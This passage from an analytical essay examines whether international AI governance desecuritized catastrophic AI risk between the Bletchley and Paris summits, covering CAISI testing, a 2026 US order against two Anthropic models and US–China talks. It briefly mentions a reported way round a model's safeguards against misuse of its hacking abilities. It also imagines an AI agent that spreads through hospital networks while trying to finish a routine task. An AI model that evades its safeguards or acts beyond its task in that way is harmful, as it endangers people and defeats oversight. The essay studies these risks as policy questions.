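The last task protects an industry more than the nation. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the officials who look for dangerous flaws in American models now have to defend American companies against foreign rules. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a leading American model, a European regulator could cite the finding to support the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

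Lutnick did not mention loss of control. The words "such as" in his statement allow for it, but loss of control would be hard to call a demonstrable risk before it happened. Rachovitsa objects that risks remain speculative unless somebody studies them. The objection is strong because evidence that a risk is real often comes from testing, and officials would decline to run the tests without such evidence. The White House's Action Plan partly corrected the omission a month later by proposing research on controlling AI systems.

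Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on Harvard Kennedy School's website, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name.

The testing record favours MacKenzie. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI kept them but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced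 models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what the model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, did not say how many of these evaluations came after the renaming or give their results. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States stopped caring about dangerous models after Vance's speech. Carvao is more convincing on accountability, because people outside government cannot learn much from a classified test.

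The change also affected the international network of institutes. According to Rachovitsa, the United States and Britain proposed renaming it, and the other members refused. Asked about the tension, the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The network later dropped "safety" from its name anyway. The more serious loss was that the United States did not take part in the second or third round of joint tests, in which institutes from several countries try out their methods together. Britain helped to lead both rounds. Making the institutes' results comparable is harder without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

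### Threats and risks in American texts

A national mandate can still lead to patient, technical work, but a government can also treat the same danger as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's article on 25 American texts helps to distinguish these approaches. They collected government documents, statements by technical organisations and experts, and press articles, mainly from CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They then read the passages where the most important codes coincided.

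They found two ways of speaking about danger, threat-based and risk-based, which roughly match securitization and Olaf Corry's riskification. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither, including a 2024 State Department text that mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

The contrast was sharpest between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of the codes in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while regulation made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent, respectively. The commission referred to China 696 times.

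Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's purpose explains much of this, since a national security commission tends to see adversaries. They noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few texts to be sure. Comparing the two documents cannot settle the matter, because they differ in authors, purpose, administration and date, and the report came out three years before ChatGPT.

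The study also does not show how common such language was in government as a whole, because the researchers looked for government documents that dealt with AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. It cites no texts more recent than 2024, so it cannot show whether the language changed after Paris.

Its most useful result is that texts about protecting humanity differ in approach. The extinction statement of 2023 was threat-based, while a series of statements by an international group of scientists also described catastrophic risks to humanity but recommended research and careful governance. What a government wants to protect is therefore separate from whether it treats the danger as an emergency. Kyle, for example, moved the British institute's attention from humanity to the nation but kept a risk-based approach.

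A national approach may also protect other countries unintentionally. If the US government makes DNA suppliers screen their orders because it fears an attack on Americans, the rest of the world becomes a little safer too. If it orders companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, those models also become harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this protection fails when governments mainly want to beat a rival. In their worst case, one country bombs another's data centres to stop it from building a decisive AI system first.

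### How far the security state had moved in

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of a company with a defence contract. They proposed a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which the great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They assumed that defence and intelligence agencies would soon play a leading part in AI.

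A week later, Leicht disputed this assumption in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan and Wæver do, treating it as a matter of degree. In his usage, AI becomes more securitised whenever decisions about it move from companies and civilian officials to the national security establishment. The Manhattan Project is at the top of his scale and consumer electronics are near the bottom.

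Leicht thought little had happened by this measure. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. When Trump presented the Stargate investment plan, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although it was a perfect occasion to claim a strategic victory. Leicht argued that the Chinese government was treating AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

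He thought there were good reasons against a government takeover of AI development. Private investors were already paying for the work, and competition among American companies was keeping the country ahead. A takeover would be extremely expensive and would anger the technology executives who supported Trump. He accepted that an outside shock could overcome these obstacles.

Leicht suspected that many predictions of securitisation were attempts to bring it about. In his view, established developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defence companies wanted contracts, and safety campaigners hoped to win over Republicans who would never vote to regulate a commercial product. Other people then adjusted their plans to fit the prediction, a reaction he parodied as "Quick, rename the safety institute!" He feared that secrecy would shut out independent experts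 and voters, and that it would be almost impossible to reverse.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells saw more movement than Leicht did. They pointed to the growing role of the Department of Homeland Security and to a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities. This was only a recommendation, so it fits Leicht's account as well as theirs. They were also more hopeful about the consequences, noting that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty to ban such weapons. Leicht's warning about secrecy still applies, because governments that keep their test results secret will find it hard to discover which dangers they share.

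In early 2025 the evidence mostly supported Leicht's view. The British institute had a new name and closer ties to the defence ministry, but companies still decided whether to release their models.

### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

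The department used export controls, which governments normally apply to goods such as weapons and advanced chips. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no details of the danger, but officials said they had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Fable was built on Mythos, a more powerful model, and the safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and could produce similar results from other companies' models, which remained available. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

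The order went well beyond anything governments had agreed at the summits. Under the Seoul pledges, companies alone decided when to hold back a model, but in this case a government forced the decision on a company within hours. The order was meant to protect the nation, and it treated everyone abroad, including allies, as a possible source of danger.

Fear of hacking may not have been the real reason for the order. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme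 national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britons from using American models.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic, which had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. He thought a government would eventually take such warnings literally. His explanation resembles Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy, except that Mythos was as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic had warned.

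Anthropic later restored access to both models. The Commerce Department also relied on powers it already had, which makes the order ordinary by Rita Floyd's standard. But the sudden withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people broke sharply with normal practice. It is the strongest evidence against Leicht's view, and the order came from the same administration whose vice-president had complained in Paris about too much caution.

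### Geneva and the talks with China

Plans for the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, give little sign that catastrophic-risk framing will return to the series. Switzerland's priorities are prosperity for all and trustworthy use, which focus on the people who might benefit from AI or be let down by it, not on a threatened nation or humanity's survival. The Swiss government has not suggested any exceptional measures. But the participants have not yet agreed on a text, and what they say about severe risks may depend on events in the months before they meet.

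The United States and China have meanwhile returned to the subject on their own. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in late September 2026 to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the American government's preferred term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

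Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the plans on 10 November, a week before he was due to travel to Shenzhen for another meeting between the two presidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes three aims:

1. The two governments would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release.
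2. They would do the same for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
3. They would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

The first two are close to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, although China stayed out of the joint testing plans there. They also go beyond the American Action Plan of 2025, in which the White House proposed sharing protective measures with allies but not with China. The third could prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company without instructions, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack.

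Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He was therefore speaking for two nations with a common problem, not for humanity as a whole. Other countries would benefit if the talks made an accident less likely, but they are not taking part.

The measures are ordinary diplomacy. Neither government has offered to slow its developers or let the other inspect a model, and Bessent told his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had been more direct in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

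## Whether the change is desecuritization

Between Bletchley and Paris, the summits' main texts lost their warning about catastrophic harm and gained passages on inclusion, jobs and energy. This change resembles what security scholars call desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. Comparing the texts is not enough to show that this happened to AI, because the term applies only if governments had first treated AI as an emergency and then went on arguing about its dangers.

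### What counts as desecuritization

In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver developed the idea from the Cold War in Europe. Communist governments in the East regarded almost any contact with Western society as a possible threat to their survival, and by calling something a security matter they claimed the right to use any means against it. Western supporters of détente, a policy of easing tension between the two blocs, wanted change in the East without provoking that reaction. Their aim, which Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics", was to reassure the regimes enough that human rights and cross-border contacts could be negotiated.

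Three years later, Wæver and his co-authors defined desecuritization as moving issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, argues that the second half matters as much as the first, so an issue must also become part of public policy, where people can debate it and governments have to decide about it.

Suppose Norland has put its power stations under army control because it fears AI-assisted sabotage. It desecuritizes the issue if parliament then ends the emergency, the energy regulator takes over, and the opposition complains about the cost of the new safety rules. If the army withdraws and no ministry takes over the work, the issue is no longer treated as a security matter, but it has not become part of ordinary politics.

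Desecuritization is hard to detect in documents. As Hansen points out, a minister cannot achieve it by announcing that something is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. When it succeeds, people stop using the language of security. They may also stop because they have lost interest, or because somebody wants the subject dropped, so the absence of the word "catastrophic" at Paris could have several explanations.

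### Hansen's four forms

Hansen compared studies that used the term and found that they described four different processes:

- Change through stabilization: the conflict continues in the background, but the parties accept each other enough to handle some of it by ordinary means. Détente is the original example. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, argued that his country had to stabilize the division of Europe in order to overcome it.
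- Replacement: one issue leaves security while another takes its place. In the 2000s, Turkey stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran mainly as a security problem, while northern Iraq became one.
- Rearticulation: a political settlement removes the grievance or danger behind the original alarm. Denmark and Germany fought two wars over their border region in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920, and later policies for the minorities on each side, turned the border into an ordinary political question and eventually into hardly any question at all.
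- Silencing: an issue drops out of discussion, and the people it affects lose by it. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes treated male ex-fighters as a danger to peace and paid to reintegrate them. The same programmes classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on the money and attention.

Hansen treats these as ideal types that can overlap in a real case. She thinks silencing stretches the theory furthest, partly because the theory has no method for identifying threats that institutions act on without anyone naming them.

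### Arguments for and against desecuritization

Wæver thought it was usually better not to treat a problem as a security issue. Officials who have declared an emergency can claim special powers and withhold information, and Hansen adds that the public may then lack the facts it needs to call for an end to the emergency.

Wæver also argued against treating environmental damage as a security problem. Most of the damage is unintentional, whereas security policy developed to deal with opponents who mean to impose their will. Thinking in terms of security also favours centralized state action, divides the world into "us" and "them", and draws attention away from a country's own part in the problem. These arguments apply well to AI accidents. For example, a government looking for a foreign enemy may miss a dangerous experiment at a domestic company.

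Critics such as the political theorist Jef Huysmans have called Wæver's preference for desecuritization technical and managerial, as though the only question were which method works best. Hansen disagrees because Wæver was a peace activist who wanted to give East European dissidents more room to act.

A harder objection is that desecuritization can have bad results. Détente required Western politicians to respect the security interests of regimes that repressed their own people. After the Second World War, Yugoslav authorities suppressed discussion of wartime atrocities by Serbian and Croatian forces. Hansen suggests this silence may have made it easier for politicians to rally followers around the same atrocities four decades later.

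Wæver accepted that some prospects are worrying enough that a responsible person should securitize them "in order to block the worst". Calling the change at Paris desecuritization would therefore not show that it was good. If the most advanced AI models really could cause a catastrophe soon, a calmer tone might be dangerous, and securitization theory provides no way to judge whether they could.

### The case in three premises

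The claim that the summits desecuritized AI depends on three premises, and all of them have to be true:

1. By the time of the Bletchley summit, governments had securitized the risk of an AI catastrophe.
2. By the time of the Paris summit, they no longer treated that risk as a security matter.
3. The risk had instead passed into ordinary political negotiation.

Many people wrote about Bletchley as though governments had declared an emergency. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) reports that the signatories acknowledged a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", but that phrase is not in the declaration. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the declaration as a "call to arms", but the work it then lists is gathering shared evidence, writing risk-based policies, and testing.

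The main objection to the first premise follows from that list. Governments at Bletchley did not claim that humanity's survival was under threat. The measures they adopted were unhurried and voluntary, so they count as riskification. The governments had not agreed on what the problem was, and in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin called this lack of consensus the first and most important challenge at the summit.

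Defenders of the premise can reply with a looser standard. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, treats stories about existential risk as securitizing moves because they mobilize political attention, authority and resources. Bletchley did that. Hansen also warns that politicians sometimes moderate their language to suit an audience while their institutions keep treating an issue as a threat. Her example is a government that speaks politely about immigrants but enforces harsh border controls.

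The reply does not save the premise. The practices at Bletchley were as mild as the words, so there was no hidden severity to uncover. And if attention and money were enough for securitization, a successful campaign against smoking would count too. This leaves only the weaker claim that some people had tried to securitize AI before the summit and had persuaded governments to take an interest.

By then, Washington had securitized a different threat, that of a rival state getting ahead. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts American export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and limits on visas for Chinese researchers as successful securitization. The chip controls were in force before Bletchley and after Paris, so an analyst who cites them to prove that AI was a security issue in 2023 also has to accept that it was still one in 2025.

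The premise that the Paris summit no longer treated catastrophic AI risk as a security matter looks stronger, because the summit statement contains so little on the subject. But Britain cited national security as part of its reason for not signing, and within days it had put "Security" in the name of its AI institute. Vance had also warned the summit about authoritarian states with stolen AI. If the premise concerns only the summit and not every government that attended, it is true of the statement and most of the speeches. It is then a much smaller claim, since a group of governments can drop a subject from a joint agenda while several of them continue to work on it at home.

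The third premise fits the summit worst. Governments at Paris negotiated over jobs, energy and market concentration, but they hardly discussed severe risks and so could not bargain over them. Writing for RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Inside the venue, discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

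A good reply is that the bargaining was happening elsewhere. The EU was drafting a code of practice under its AI Act, and American states were considering their own laws. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who also wrote about Paris for RUSI, found promising procedures for managing the risks of frontier models in the first drafts of the European code.

However, this kind of politics had started before Paris. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman in November 2023, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies that build powerful AI. Asking for tougher rules than the government wants is ordinary opposition politics. If this kind of politics made AI risk a normal political issue in 2025, it was already one in 2023. In that case, AI risk did not become a normal political issue between the two summits,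 and the change at Paris needs a description other than desecuritization.

### Four other descriptions

Each of the following descriptions leads to different expectations about the texts, speeches and institutions.

| Description | What the record should show | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A securitizing move that failed | Someone says survival is at stake and asks for exceptional measures, and governments refuse | Good for some campaigners, poor for governments |
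| Risk management that lost priority | Testing and research continue, but leaders give them less time and make fewer new promises | Good |
| Silencing | People who control the agenda keep the subject or its advocates out | Partial |
| Replacement of humanity by the nation | Protecting the country takes the place of protecting humanity | Good for Britain and the United States, poor for the summit texts |

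#### A securitizing move that failed

The extinction statement of May 2023 was an attempt to securitize AI, and it failed to the extent that governments never accepted its claim in full. But governments did not refuse exceptional measures, because nobody had asked for any. The statement's signatories asked only that the risk be treated as a "global priority", and Sunak ruled out a rush to regulate.

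Wæver's own example of failure was much more dramatic. In 1989, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe could no longer restore order by invoking security, because their elites had stopped believing in it and nobody wanted to take charge. He argued that a leader who invokes security always takes a risk, since the attempt may fail. Sunak took very little risk because he told people not to lose sleep and proposed measures that most governments could support, so there was no great public failure when later summit hosts changed the subject.

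*High vs. Low AGI* argues that abstract warnings meet resistance when they conflict with people's experience at work, and succeed more easily when people have no such experience. This may help explain why the stronger claim did not spread. For example, an official whose chatbot cannot format a table may find it hard to imagine the same technology ending civilization. The explanation is plausible, but the summit record contains no direct evidence for it. As models improve, experience at work could also make the warnings easier to believe.

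#### Risk management that lost priority

The main advantage of this description is that it does not require a past emergency. If it is right, specialists should have continued their work while leaders moved to other subjects, and most of the evidence from Paris fits. Bengio's group finished its report, companies kept publishing safety frameworks, and the British and American institutes kept testing models. Meanwhile, governments only "noted" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits in their statement, which in diplomatic language is just short of ignoring them, according to an article from eTrade for all.

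The thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to propose by Paris also fit this pattern. No government said it had changed its mind about them, but progress depended on someone continuing to push for them, and France, the host, had other priorities.

Desecuritization and loss of priority lead to different expectations about what happens next, although a defender of desecuritization might call them the same thing because in both cases an issue is treated less urgently. An issue that has returned from emergency to ordinary politics should still produce arguments, votes and compromises, while one that has lost priority may produce nothing until something goes wrong. However, describing the change as a loss of priority does not explain why it happened, and a deliberate decision to suppress the subject could leave much of the same evidence.

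#### Silencing

There is some evidence of silencing, which requires more than neglect. Banners in the main hall carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Campos and Touzet. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that the opening address dismissed existential risk in similar terms. He thought discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised".

There are also reports of American pressure. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) states that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes a similar account to The Times, which reported that Washington had made leaving out such references a condition for the text. The text still referred to the environment and the UN. It left out existential risk, but France also had little wish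 to include it.

The evidence about companies is mixed. Campos and Touzet write that the Paris programme excluded any follow-up from companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul. The CSIS account puts more weight on the companies' own behaviour, since they used their time on stage to promote their products. Both could be true, and showing which mattered more would require the organisers' correspondence with the companies.

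Even if the organisers did push the subject aside, the comparison with Sierra Leone fits poorly. The women in Hansen's example lost support they needed, and the people running the programmes did not recognise them as fighters at all. Bengio and the heads of AI companies could get a newspaper interview whenever they liked. If anyone resembled those women, it was people who might suffer from a dangerous model and had no seat at any of the summits, from Bletchley to Paris. Silencing is a fair word for parts of the Paris programme but too strong for the change as a whole.

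#### Replacement of humanity by the nation

The remaining possibility is that governments kept worrying about dangerous AI but changed whom they wanted to protect. Much of the record in Britain and the United States fits this, since both governments came to justify their tests of advanced models as protecting the nation. We would expect this shift from Nathan Sears's account of why states rarely put humanity first.

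The idea that the nation replaced humanity as what needs protecting from AI fits the summit texts much less well. The Bletchley signatories did not mention humanity, and the Paris statement did not substitute the nation. Many governments signed both texts without adopting a national security view of AI in either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that the United States, the EU and China use similar language about AI threats while governing different things, so a single description may never fit all the participants.

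Hansen's term "replacement" also fits this case only loosely. It describes one issue leaving security as a different one enters, but here the issue stayed the same and the thing that needed protection changed. Hansen says analysts should ask whether a replacement changes the character of the politics or merely substitutes one enemy for another. Here it did change the character, because the original warning was about models escaping human control and involved no enemy, whereas a country that fears for its lead in AI can name a rival.

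Wæver's remarks about the environment help explain why the national version had the advantage. Security institutions exist to deal with opponents. Officials know how to respond to a foreign army of hackers with export controls, spies and alliances, but they have no comparable routine for an accident. On this view, some governments treated AI more as a security issue after Bletchley, which is the opposite of desecuritization.

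### Two thought experiments

If the United States had signed the Paris statement after Vance's speech, there would have been no headlines about a refusal, and the summit would have looked more like a diplomatic success. But the statement would have contained the same amount about severe risk, and Bengio's report would still have been sidelined.

Commentators often combined two separate losses. Torchio took the British and American refusals as a sign of "stark changes in the narrative on AI safety" and of a crisis of multilateralism. If the United States had signed, the complaint about multilateralism would be weaker, because Washington would have joined a text that supports the UN, but the complaint about safety would be just as strong. MacCarthy even wanted the United States to sign in order to end discussion of existential risk. The New Delhi summit a year later was nearly a test of this.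 The United States signed a text with even less about risk in it, and its signature was no evidence of greater concern for safety.

The second thought experiment keeps the American refusal but changes the events before the summit. In this version, a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down hospitals in four countries in January 2025, and hundreds of patients die. Macron could still announce his data centres, but it is hard to believe that leaders would agree a statement with no mention of cyber-attacks. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a major incident might quickly raise the importance of AI risk. He expected countries to cooperate first on attacks of this kind, since China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer networks to defend than any criminal group.

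If severe risk returned to the agenda within a month of the incident, that would mean governments had not settled the problem beforehand. This would count strongly against rearticulation, in which a political solution has removed the danger. Loss of priority would seem a better description, because the institutes and their tests would be ready whenever leaders wanted them. Silencing would be more convincing if the organisers still tried to keep Bengio out of the main hall.

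The hospitals could instead go down because a company's own AI agent, with no criminal gang behind it, spreads through their networks while trying to finish a routine task, killing the same number of people. A government that wants to prevent catastrophe, whatever its source, should respond about as strongly in both cases. A government concerned mainly with enemies will do much more after the criminal attack, especially if the gang turns out to be Chinese or Russian. A shift from protecting humanity to protecting the nation would then explain its behaviour better than a loss of interest in risk.

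Such experiments cannot show what governments would have done. The 2026 alarm over the Mythos model is only a partial substitute, because it concerned what a model could do, not a disaster that had already happened. Even so, the American response came through private calls, national powers and later direct talks with China, and the summit series played little part.

### How analysts judged the change

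The people who saw Paris as a loss disagreed about how to recover. Torchio thought the lack of any substantial safety commitment was a failure, but told Europeans to treat the new emphasis on growth as an opportunity. She wanted Europe to enforce its own laws and stay involved in the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, and thought it would be a mistake to steer the New Delhi summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that extreme risks, growth and social harms would get in each other's way, and that a narrower process on the most advanced models would have a better chance of winning American support.

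*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) accommodates both by proposing two tracks. One, for countries with significant capabilities and the companies based there, would cover the governance of advanced AI. Campos and Touzet liked a similar proposal. If it failed, they wanted a new forum, and they pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power. By contrast, The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* argues that the whole series should return to Bletchley's principles at the next summit in Switzerland, with academics in a leading role.

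These proposals differ partly on the factual question of whether a small group would get more done, and partly on who deserves a say. The most effective proposal can still be unfair. In a separate track for advanced AI, for example, Kenya's government might have no vote on how safe a frontier model has to be, although an accident with that model could affect Kenya as easily as California.

Supporters of the change called it a correction. For eTrade for all, Paris was "a triumph of clarity and purpose" because it turned from speculative dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the concentration of power. MacCarthy took a similar view, but was wrong to write that the Seoul summit had concentrated on AI safety to the exclusion of almost everything else, since its leaders' declaration gave innovation and inclusivity equal prominence. The claim that Paris gave more attention to present harms is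 harder to assess, because it holds for parts of the statement, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms at the summit was also "notably muted".

Pouget, writing seven months before Paris, came closest to describing the French agenda as desecuritization. He thought France was resisting an American and British security framing that might lead other countries to accept restrictive rules in exchange for access to AI. He also warned that France had to offer its own way of dealing with AI's risks, because simply rejecting the existing one would antagonize allies and cause confusion. France did this only in part. It offered a real programme for public interest AI, but its response on extreme risk was largely a slogan about science fiction.

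Whether France moved away from a security framing depends on how one defines securitization, which more evidence would not settle. Under a strict definition, the measures that worried Pouget were ordinary ones. His underlying concern, that a few powerful countries were deciding what everyone should fear, is reasonable whether or not one calls this securitization.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises the same concern about AI companies and safety organisations. It argues that they have used talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to take over decisions about acceptable danger that belong to the public. It calls for AI models in defence and other critical systems to meet established safety thresholds like those engineers developed for nuclear technology, which is stricter than anything in the Paris statement. A critic can therefore reject the language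 of existential risk and still think the Paris statement was far too weak.

Analysts also disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI is, the factual question that divided them most. Better tests and more experience could narrow that disagreement. But even if every scientist agreed that a new model had a one in ten thousand chance of causing a million deaths, governments would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether people in countries that do not build such models should have any say in the decision.
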